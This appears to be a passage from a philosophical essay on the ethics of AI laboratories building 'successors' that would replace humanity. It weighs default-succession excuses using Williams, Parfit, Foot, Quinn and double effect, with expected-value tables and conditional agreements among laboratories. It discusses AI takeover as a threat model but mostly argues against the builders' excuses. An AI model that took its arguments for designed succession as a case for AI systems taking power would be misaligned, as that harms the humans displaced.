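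Glover answers that people can examine their moral feelings and discount some of them without losing their integrity. Someone who is revolted by animal experiments might decide, after thinking about medical research, that their first reaction was exaggerated.

George is in much the same position as a researcher who dreads AI successors but joins a company that builds them because a less careful person would otherwise take the job. If Williams is right, that researcher may refuse, even if refusing leads to a somewhat worse successor. But Williams's reason depends on what the person cares about. It gives much less reason to refuse to enthusiasts such as Daniel Faggella, who has long hoped for a worthy successor and so wouldn't betray any commitment by helping to build one.

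Williams gives a different verdict in his other example. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers, as a guest's privilege, to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier will kill all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but not obviously right. He suggests it may matter that the people in danger are real and in front of Jim.

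Jim's decision saves nineteen people who would otherwise die. A designer of successors might compare herself to him, and she would be saving people too if her successor would let humans live on in comfort while the default would leave them to starve. But if humans would die out either way and her machines would merely be happier than the default ones, she wouldn't save anyone. The villagers also ask Jim to act, whereas humanity hasn't asked any laboratory to replace it.

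### Two gunmen

Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we judge each gunman only by the difference he made, neither did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

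He then defined the group as the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without the word "smallest", we could also blame the dancer Fred Astaire, since the man would have lived if the two gunmen and Astaire had all acted differently.

Suppose three laboratories can each build AI that would take over, so humans avoid succession only if all three refrain. If all three build it, each belongs to the group that caused the succession, and none is excused by the fact that the other two would have caused it anyway.

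Parfit's rule treats people who act later differently. In another of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life by an act that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it. X is the real murderer, because the man would have lived if X had acted differently.

Designers of successors would presumably like to say that other people have already ruined humanity's chances and that they themselves are only making the best of it. This might be fair if they had no part in making default succession certain, but it is much less convincing if they have spent ten years in the race that made it so.

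Parfit later changed his mind about joint harm. In an unfinished paper, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that we should judge each person's act separately, by its likely effects given what that person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knows about the other, each expects to kill a man who would otherwise live, so each acts wrongly. If they plan the shooting together, each does wrong by agreeing to it, because agreeing makes the other more likely to shoot.

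In the hardest version, each gunman shoots only because he expects the other to. Parfit's answer depends on whether holding back could do harm. If it couldn't, each should hold back as long as there is the slightest chance that the other will too. But in some cases holding back alone makes things worse, and then each person has to work out what the others are likely to do.

This distinction matters for the default-trajectory argument, whose second premise is only that the default successor would be no better than a designed one. If the two would be equally good, a laboratory that held back would lose nothing except perhaps money and fame, and it might help save the human future. On Parfit's later view, it should hold back if there is any chance that doing so would help. To have a real excuse, the laboratory has to claim that its successor would be *better* than the one its rivals would build.

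### How likely does the default have to be?

Suppose a future that humans go on shaping is worth 100, a default successor is worth 20, and a designed successor is worth 60. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to see what the excuse requires. As before, *p* is the probability that refraining leads to the default, so the value of refraining is

100 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 100 − 80*p*.

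Designing is better only if 60 is more than 100 − 80*p*, so *p* has to be above 0.5. If the designers are less skilled or less lucky, *p* has to be higher.

| What the laboratory produces | Average value of designing | Designing is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| A successor worth 60 | 60 | 0.5 |
| A successor worth 60 half the time, otherwise 20 | 40 | 0.75 |
| A successor worth 30 | 30 | 0.875 |
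| A successor worth 30 half the time, otherwise 20 | 25 | 0.9375 |
| A successor worth 60 half the time, otherwise −20 | 20 | never |

Andrew Critch's 2024 forecast would put *p* at 0.85 or higher. That is high enough to make designing better in the first two rows, but perhaps not in the third. In the last row, where a failed design creates something worse than an empty planet, designing wouldn't be better even if the default were certain.

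The result also depends on how much better a human future would be. If a human future were worth a million instead of 100, *p* would have to be above 0.99996 to justify creating a successor worth 60.

Laboratories can also change *p*. Suppose a laboratory raises it from 0.90 to 0.92 by publishing a method that its rivals can use, or by persuading a government that regulation is pointless. The value of refraining then falls from 28 to 26.4. The loss of 1.6 units is a small share of 100, but it would equal 128 million lives if the 100 units stood for the lives of all 8 billion people alive today, and it would be far greater if they stood for the whole future.

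Parfit thinks it is a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are high. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth worrying about, but a nuclear engineer should worry about the same chance of killing a million people. A laboratory that produced a successor worth 60 would more than make up for the 1.6 units. If it joined the race and lost, it would have raised the chance of the default with no benefit to offset that.

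### What a single probability leaves out

Even if *p* is high, the default could be decades away. Everyone will die eventually, but murder is still wrong, because the victim would have lived longer. Parfit goes further and says that killing is wrong *only* if it shortens the victim's life. Even on this view, a laboratory does something wrong if it replaces humans in ten years when the default would have taken sixty.

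If the fifty extra years are worth 5 units, a default that arrives late is worth 25 in total instead of 20. The required *p* then rises from 0.5 to about 0.53 for a successor worth 60, and from 0.875 to about 0.93 for a successor worth 30. Timing therefore matters most to laboratories whose successor would be only slightly better than the default.

The example also gives the default a single value of 20. That could be the average of two very different, equally likely futures, for example one in which human descendants with strange values take over, worth 80, and one in which machines make minds suffer, worth −40. A laboratory that designed a successor now would get 60 in either case. If it could wait to see which default was coming, it would design a successor only to prevent the second future, and its average would be 70. Even if humans were certain to lose their place, the laboratory would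 do better to wait, provided it could still act in time.

A third problem is that *p* may be high only because builders think it is.

### Why predictions of succession can come true

Suppose two laboratories both prefer a human future. Each thinks its own successor would be worth 60 and its rival's 20. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first and so expects a value of 40. The table shows the values from one laboratory's point of view.

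| | The rival refrains | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory refrains | 100 | 20 |
| This laboratory builds | 60 | 40 |

The laboratory should build if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is more than two-thirds. Otherwise, it should refrain.

Suppose each laboratory thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will build a successor. Both then build one, and each can say afterwards that it was right about the other. If both had put the chance at 60%, both would have refrained, and humans would have kept their place. The technology and the laboratories' values are the same in both cases, but a difference of ten percentage points in what they expect of each other changes a future worth 100 into one that each expects to be worth 40.

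As with Jedlička's bank run, people who announce that nobody can stop succession may help bring it about. Glover ends his essay by suggesting, half jokingly, that people should sometimes keep quiet about a sound no-difference excuse, because he worried that others would use the same excuse when it wasn't sound. In an AI race, even a sound excuse could do damage, because a laboratory that told its rivals it was building only because they would build might convince them that it wasn't going to stop.

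This explanation doesn't work for everyone. A builder who would rather have an AI successor than a human future will build one regardless of what others do. If even one capable laboratory has such a leader, the others are right to expect succession. Companies may also replace workers with AI to save money, without any view about who will run the world. Expectations can therefore explain part of a high *p*, but nobody knows how much.

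To the extent that succession would come anyway because builders expect one another to build, their excuse is weaker. In Williams's story, the captain might tell Jim that his refusal to shoot leaves the captain no alternative but to kill the villagers. Williams says this would be a lie, because the captain would still be choosing to kill them. AI company leaders who say their rivals leave them no choice are making a similar claim. Their rivals may have given them a strong reason to build, but they still choose to build, and doing so gives their rivals the same reason.

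### One laboratory or all of them

Builders can reply that they didn't create this situation and can't end it alone. If one laboratory stops and four others continue, *p* might be 0.95. Stopping would then be worth 24, compared with 60 for a designed successor. But if *p* would be 0.3 with all five stopped, stopping together would be worth 76. Each laboratory can therefore defend its own decision to build, although all five would do better to stop.

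In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit says it isn't enough for a person to do the best he can while taking everyone else's behavior as fixed. He should also ask whether he belongs to a group that could have done better together. If he could have persuaded the group to do better, he should have.

Parfit describes a conditional agreement that could help. Each laboratory promises to stop building successors if all the others promise the same. Because the agreement takes effect only if everyone joins, each laboratory's decision to join makes a difference. If four of the five laboratories have signed and the fifth refuses, it can no longer say that its restraint would have changed nothing.

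Such an agreement also tests whether builders mean what they say. A laboratory that builds only because others will has nothing to lose by signing, since it can keep building if anyone refuses. If it won't sign, it may not trust the others to keep their promises. Better inspections could help with that. Otherwise, it probably has another reason to build, such as money or a wish for AI to succeed us.

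Parfit says that conditional agreements work only if people can communicate and trust each other, and that it is hard to get everyone in a large group to join. Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI, so they might conceivably all join. A partial agreement might not be enough. If four of the five laboratories stopped and *p* fell only to 0.8, refraining would be worth 36, so each of the four would still do better to build a successor worth 60. They would need the fifth to join, or a government to stop it.

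Climate policy raises a similar problem, which economists call carbon leakage. When one country limits its emissions, some factories move to places with weaker rules, so politicians can say that the limits achieve little. Rendall (2015), in *Carbon leakage and the argument from no difference*, argues that even if leakage justified industrialized countries in keeping their emissions high, it couldn't excuse business as usual. Similarly, a laboratory might be justified in building for now and still be wrong to lobby against an agreement or to publish research that helps more competitors join the race.

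### If the default were certain

Suppose, finally, that *p* is 1, so the default will come whatever the laboratory does and whatever agreements anyone signs. Refraining is then worth 20, and any design with an average value above 20 is better, including the successor worth 30 and even the one that is worth 30 only half the time. The value of a human future, however high, no longer affects the comparison, because that future is impossible. The choice depends only on how good the two successors would be, including how they would treat the people alive when they take over.

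Succession by default would also have to come at about the same time to excuse the act. If it were certain but three centuries away, a laboratory that created a successor now would be taking three centuries from humanity, and that successor would have to be much better than the default one to make up for them.

If the timing were the same and the designed successor treated people at least as well, the laboratory wouldn't have made anyone now alive worse off. Many people would still think its staff had done something wrong, just as they would blame both gunmen even if each had known for certain that the other would fire. They would have to object to what the staff did or intended, since they couldn't object to the result.

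## Is intending succession worse than allowing it?

Two histories of the next century could end identically, with the same machines taking over in the same year and treating the people then alive in the same way, even though a laboratory set out to bring this about in only one of them. Someone who judges acts only by their results will think the two equally bad, but most people feel that something is worse about the intended one.

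Two philosophical distinctions might explain why creating successors on purpose feels worse than letting succession happen by default: the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and the distinction between intending harm and merely foreseeing it. They are easy to confuse because people who do harm often intend it. But a driver who hits a child she never saw does harm without intending it, and a nephew who watches his rich uncle choke may intend the death he allows.

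### Doing and allowing

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, thought that negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, are usually stricter than positive duties, which are duties to help them. Parents have a strong duty to feed their starving children, for example, but they may not commit murder to get the food. Foot thought there was surely something wrong with most of us for letting people in poor countries starve, but she called it nonsense to pretend that only the law treats this differently from sending them poisoned food. On this view, a laboratory that takes the future away from humans breaks a stricter duty than a government that fails to protect that future.

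The best-known argument against the distinction uses two cases that James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones comes in to drown his own cousin, finds him already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels thought Jones was just as bad as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two replies. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, pointed out that a factor can matter in some cases without mattering in all of them, so one matched pair of cases can't settle the question. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction is about how much it takes to justify harm, not how bad unjustified harm is. Police need a weaker reason than your neighbor does to enter your house without permission, but if they have no good reason, their break-in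 is at least as bad as the neighbor's. Smith and Jones have no justification, so they can be equally wicked even if killing is usually harder to justify than letting die.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, bases this stricter standard on rights. He argues that if other people could injure or kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would belong to the community rather than to you. Similarly, humanity's place in the world wouldn't really be its own if a laboratory could take it whenever successors would gain more than humans lost. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn shows only that some rights must take priority over others, since a rule that protected the upper half of the body before the lower half would also give people some say over their bodies. Fiona Woollard tries to fill the gap by arguing that a person's body belongs to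 her only if others may neither damage it nor demand its use, so she needs protection from harm as well as permission to refuse to help others.

On Jonathan Bennett's account, you do harm if most of the ways you could have behaved would have avoided it, and you allow harm if most of them would have led to it. If a slug dies because you put salt on it, nearly anything else you could have done would have spared it, whereas if it dies because you didn't move it out of a car's path, most other things you could have done would also have left it there. Described this way, the distinction hardly seems to matter morally, and Bennett thinks it doesn't.

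A designer who builds humanity's successors brings about succession, rather than allowing it, even if it would have happened anyway. Its inevitability may still excuse her in some other way. Bennett's account implies that she only allows it if her rivals are sure to build a successor, because humans will then lose their place however she behaves. But Howard-Snyder has a counterexample that closely matches her case. An assassin called Sassan shoots a man, knowing that a second assassin will shoot the man if Sassan hesitates. Almost everything Sassan could have done would have ended in the man's death, but Sassan plainly killed him.

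### Intending and foreseeing

Under the doctrine of double effect, a principle that goes back to Thomas Aquinas, people may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when they may not cause it as a means to the same end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* includes the example of two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's will. The other bombs a weapons factory, knowing that just as many civilians living beside it will die. Many people think that only the second raid could be permissible.

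Foot compared the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer toward five workmen or toward one, with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each can save five people by doing something that kills one, but people who would steer toward the one workman are appalled by the execution. The driver doesn't need the workman to die, and if the man found a foothold at the side of the tunnel, the driver wouldn't climb down and kill him. The judge does need his victim dead, and if the hanging failed he would have to kill him some other way.

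A laboratory that wants to replace humans is like the judge, because if people unexpectedly kept control, its plan would have failed and it would have to try something else. A company that only wanted money could be just as rich in a world that humans still ran. In practice, this difference makes a deliberate attempt more dangerous. Foot set that point aside, however, because it is about how likely the harm is, and she wanted to know whether the aim matters by itself.

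Foot came to think that the difference between intending a death and merely foreseeing it matters very little. In another of her cases, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the fumes will kill a sixth patient who can't be moved. His death would be of no use to anyone, so the doctors wouldn't intend it, but Foot thinks they would still be doing him an injury, and that his relatives could presumably sue. She concluded that it matters much more whether we injure people or merely fail to help them. Companies that expect their AI to replace humans therefore can't easily excuse themselves by calling the replacement a side effect of something useful, since the death in the hospital is one too.

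Quinn still thought the doctrine was partly right. In a companion paper on double effect, he argued that the real objection is to deliberately involving people in a plan that harms them, and that it is worse to make use of them than to want them out of the way. A pilot who bombs civilians to frighten their government needs the civilians to be there. Someone who wants machines to have the planet would be just as satisfied if humans had never lived on it. So designers of successors would be treating us as an obstacle, which on Quinn's view is bad but not as bad as using us.

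### Four ways to the same end

The table shows how both distinctions apply to four routes to a world that humans no longer shape, assuming the result is equally good or bad on each.

| Route | Doing or allowing? | Intended or foreseen? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory designs a successor in order to replace humans | Doing | Intended |
| A company builds AI for profit and expects it to replace humans | Doing | Foreseen |
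| A government could prevent replacement by regulating AI, but doesn't | Allowing | Usually foreseen, sometimes intended |
| Values drift for centuries until nobody like us is left | Unclear | Mostly neither |

The most important moral difference is between the company and the government if Foot is right, but between the laboratory and the company if defenders of double effect are right.

A government that does nothing to prevent succession may still be at fault, because its officials may intend what they allow. For example, an official might block regulation because he wants AI to take over. Foot imagines someone who refuses to feed a beggar so that the beggar will die and researchers can use his body. She thinks we would be inclined to see this as an injury to the beggar, not just a failure to help him.

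Elizabeth Anscombe, replying to Foot in the same issue of the *Oxford Review*, thought that if a rescuer takes his boat to one stranded person instead of several, none of the others can say he wronged them, since he was using the boat to help someone. By her standard, citizens would have no complaint against a government that used all its limited powers to prevent a different disaster, but they would have one if it had the power to prevent succession and left that power unused.

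Regulation would only stop a company from doing harm, not force it to rescue anyone. In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, Maria has to choose between her own life and Wilfred's. A bystander may stop her from running him over to save herself, but may not force her to help if she would merely be leaving him unrescued. A government that stopped a company from replacing humans would be like the bystander who stops Maria's car.

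Repealing a safety law is harder to classify as doing or allowing harm than never passing one. In an example by Jeff McMahan, a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to have killed him. But if the firefighter moved the net to catch five other people, he would only have let the first one die. McMahan thinks the difference depends partly on who provided the protection. A government that withdrew its own rules might therefore be allowing harm, while a company that got them repealed by lobbying would be closer to doing it.

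No one is obviously to blame for value drift, because parents, teachers and songwriters all change other people's values a little, mostly without knowing where the changes will lead. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if doing harm is especially hard to justify, we should do almost nothing, because nearly all our acts will cause some harm in the distant future. Charlotte Unruh answers that the stricter standard for doing harm applies only when an act raises somebody's risk of harm, judged by what we could know beforehand. On her view, the standard would apply to a company that expected its AI to replace humans, but not to a parent telling a bedtime story.

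### Building for profit

Hardly any AI development fits the first row of the table. Even by Andrew Critch's guess, only a small minority of developers feel okay with causing human extinction, and those who do aren't necessarily aiming for it. Most development fits the second row better, though many developers foresee only a risk of replacement. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies kept building more powerful AI.

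The gradual displacement that Critch and Jan Kulveit fear would consist largely of companies like these and their customers doing ordinary business. People call it the default because nobody aims at it, even though people build every part of it. "Deliberate" and "default" are therefore the ends of a scale. In between are people who build AI for money and would welcome a takeover, people who don't care either way, and people who dread it but expect a rival to go ahead.

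A profit motive is a poor defense. Foot describes merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, and compares them with imaginary gravediggers who sell the same oil to create orders for graves. The gravediggers want people to die and the merchants don't, but she says both are murderers. Believers in double effect can agree with her, because earning a living doesn't justify killing people, whether or not the deaths are intended.

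A company building AI to cure diseases would have a better case. But under the traditional conditions, the good must be large enough to compensate for the harm, and anyone who could achieve it without the harm should do so. Michael Walzer adds that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some risk or loss to reduce it. If narrower AI could find the same cures a few years later without replacing anyone, the company would have to build the narrower AI instead.

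It is also doubtful that replacement would be only a side effect. OpenAI's charter describes its goal as highly autonomous AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A company with this goal could say that it wants only to do people's work, and that their loss of power is an unfortunate consequence. Foot mocks this kind of excuse with the example of a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave as the water rises. The explorers trapped behind him use dynamite to get out, and they can't claim that they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces" and not to kill him.

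No agreed test exists for when a harm is too close to the plan to count as a side effect. Losing every job isn't as close to losing all power as being blown up is to dying, because people without jobs can still vote and own property. But the fewer of these other sources of power people have, the weaker the company's excuse that their loss of power is only a side effect.

We may also call something intentional partly because we already disapprove of it. In 2003 Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a new program purely to make money and doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the program harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. People who call AI companies' behavior deliberate may similarly be condemning it rather than giving a reason to condemn it.

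A company can also go from allowing harm to doing it without changing its behavior. Quinn imagines a man on a train, hurrying to save some drowning people, who sees someone tied to the track ahead. If he could stop the train but lets it run on because it is taking him where he wants to go, Quinn says he kills the person, even though he hasn't moved. In the same way, a company that noticed its systems were pushing humans out, and left the systems running because they made money, would be doing harm, not just allowing it.

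Companies may also have special duties because of what they have already built. Jason Hanna discusses a poisoner who can still warn her victim before he drinks. If she has to choose between warning him and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn him. By this standard, a company that had helped make succession likely would have to prioritize undoing its contribution over many other good causes.

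### Is there a course to divert?

Derek Shiller calls the distinction between doing and allowing "highly suspect". He thinks it seems plausible partly because people who do harm usually intend it. He accepts that intentions may matter, but his principles about future generations don't mention them. His proposal does involve an intention, because he wants human extinction as a means and not just as a side effect. This leaves him open to an objection about intentions, but he avoids the most serious part of it by ruling out force.

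In a footnote, Shiller considers another reason to think that we must not harm the future but needn't improve it. Perhaps history is already heading somewhere, and our duty is only to avoid diverting it toward something worse. He replies that this makes sense only if we can say where history is heading independently of our own actions. There may be no such trajectory when the future depends on what we choose, as it would if we could replace humanity.

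The footnote draws on Carolina Sartorio's *Moral inertia* (2008), which argues that ordinary morality puts some pressure on us not to intervene when we could divert a threat or a benefit from one group of people to another. If a runaway trolley is going to kill one person, she thinks you may not divert it toward one other person. If it is going to kill five and you could send it toward three or toward one, she thinks you may send it toward the one or do nothing, but may not send it toward the three.

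The philosopher Tim Henning (2025) defends a similar idea in *Killing, letting die, and normative inertia*. He argues that switching the trolley from one person to another is wrong because it is no better than leaving it alone, not because it is worse. Making decisions takes time and effort, so rational people change what is already going to happen only if they might improve it. Someone who switches the trolley therefore treats the death of the person on the side track as the better outcome, which is wrong if both lives are worth the same. Kagan says that anyone who believes in a special rule against doing harm must show what makes doing harm worse than allowing it. Henning's argument would answer this challenge by explaining why switching is wrong without claiming that it is worse.

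If he is right, the default-trajectory argument may fail even when default succession is certain. Its premises allow the two successors to be equally good, but moral inertia would require the designed one to be better. Sartorio, however, thinks moral inertia applies only when a threat moves from one group to another. If the same people would lose their place either way, the laboratory doesn't divert a threat. It would divert one if it displaced people alive now and the default would have displaced a later generation.

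Richard Yetter Chappell rejects moral inertia altogether. In *Natural Agents and Status-Quo Bias* (2011), he imagines a man whose habit of pulling switches is so ingrained that it takes effort not to pull one. Chappell finds it absurd to demand that effort when one person will die either way. Sartorio could reply that the habit is part of the natural course of events, so pulling the switch leaves things on course. But the way the man makes decisions is also part of nature, and if that counts too, whatever he does will be the natural course and moral inertia will forbid nothing.

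The claim that succession will come anyway has the same weakness. Suppose forecasters put the chance of succession at 95% if a certain laboratory builds a successor and 50% if it doesn't, and are eight-ninths sure that it will. Their overall forecast is then 90%. The laboratory could quote that figure and say that its work adds only five percentage points, but in this example building adds 45. The 90% already includes the laboratory's likely decision to build, which is under its control.

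Henning tries to avoid this problem by defining the default as what would be likely if the agent made no further choice. That works for a bystander at a switch, but a laboratory with a budget and a five-year plan would carry on if it made no further choice, so stopping would count as the change. Even then, his rule would allow the laboratory to stop if stopping made a better outcome more likely.

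Shiller's footnote is therefore a problem for the default-trajectory argument as well as for the duty he was attacking. If the future depends so much on our choices that it has no particular course, nobody can say that succession was coming anyway. A defender of the argument could reply that only the details depend on us, and that some successor will take over whatever we do. This is coherent, since tiny accidents can determine who will be alive in 2200 without determining whether machines will run the economy. But if the future has a course in this looser sense, a laboratory could change it for the worse, and Shiller's reason for doubting a duty not to do so no longer applies.

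### What a designer takes on

Someone who plans a succession could ask people's permission first, which is impossible with a drift in values because nobody knows where it will lead or has the power to call it off. A laboratory that went ahead without asking the people it would replace would have made everyone's decision for them. Quinn's argument about having a say over one's own body would count against that.

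It is less clear what would count as consent. If everyone had to agree, one person could block the plan, but a majority vote would override people like Nina Panickssery who want their own families to stay human. Buying a chatbot subscription isn't consent to everything that a billion subscriptions lead to. A company that expects its AI to replace humans but doesn't tell its customers or the public also denies them a say. The consent objection therefore applies to anyone who knows succession is coming and could ask for consent, whether or not they want it to happen.

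Designers would also owe something to the successors themselves. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that if we create AIs with minds like ours, we will owe them more than we owe human strangers, because we will have brought them into existence and decided what they are like. They compare this duty with what parents owe their children and what a god would owe its creatures. In one example, someone builds a robot with a human-level mind and pays $10 a month to maintain it, then decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead. They argue that he can't justify this by saying that the robot wouldn't have existed without him. In later work they add that designers should give such AIs enough self-respect to stand up for their own interests.

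A company that made conscious AI for profit would have these duties too, though it might never ask whether its products had feelings. A designer who calls her creation a worthy successor can't plead the same ignorance, because she has claimed that it matters how the successor lives. If she chooses its desires badly, the successor may have to live with them for thousands of years.

A designer who created a successor on purpose would also share the blame for what it did. Parents are only partly to blame for a cruel son, because they didn't choose his temperament. A designer who chose her successor's values and gave it power over everyone would have less of an excuse, though her share of the blame would presumably shrink as the successor changed itself. Woollard thinks that whether designers of machines do harm or merely allow it depends partly on norms that people haven't established yet. Until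 they do, it will be hard to say when responsibility passes from the designer to the machine.

### The case for having a designer

Another advantage of intended succession is that there is somebody to blame. If a laboratory announces a plan to replace humans, legislators can forbid it, employees can quit, and a court can order the laboratory to stop. When a million managers each replace a department with AI, there is no single plan to forbid. But after a succession, only the successor could hold its makers to account, and it might well be grateful to them, so people would have to act before the laboratory succeeded.

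A designer can also test a design and abandon it, while nobody has the authority to cancel economic displacement if the early results look bad. How much this helps depends on what the designer wants. Someone who has wanted to create a successor for decades has a motive to explain away a bad result. A company that wants money will drop a design that loses money, but it might keep a dangerous one that is profitable.

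Creators' duties make it harder to abandon a design. If an early version is conscious and turns out to be cruel, its makers can't scrap it as they would a faulty car. They might have to keep it running somewhere it couldn't hurt anyone, for as long as it wanted to live. A laboratory that found a good design on its hundredth try could have ninety-nine others to look after. It could avoid this by testing only unconscious versions, but then it wouldn't find out whether the successor's life was worth living.
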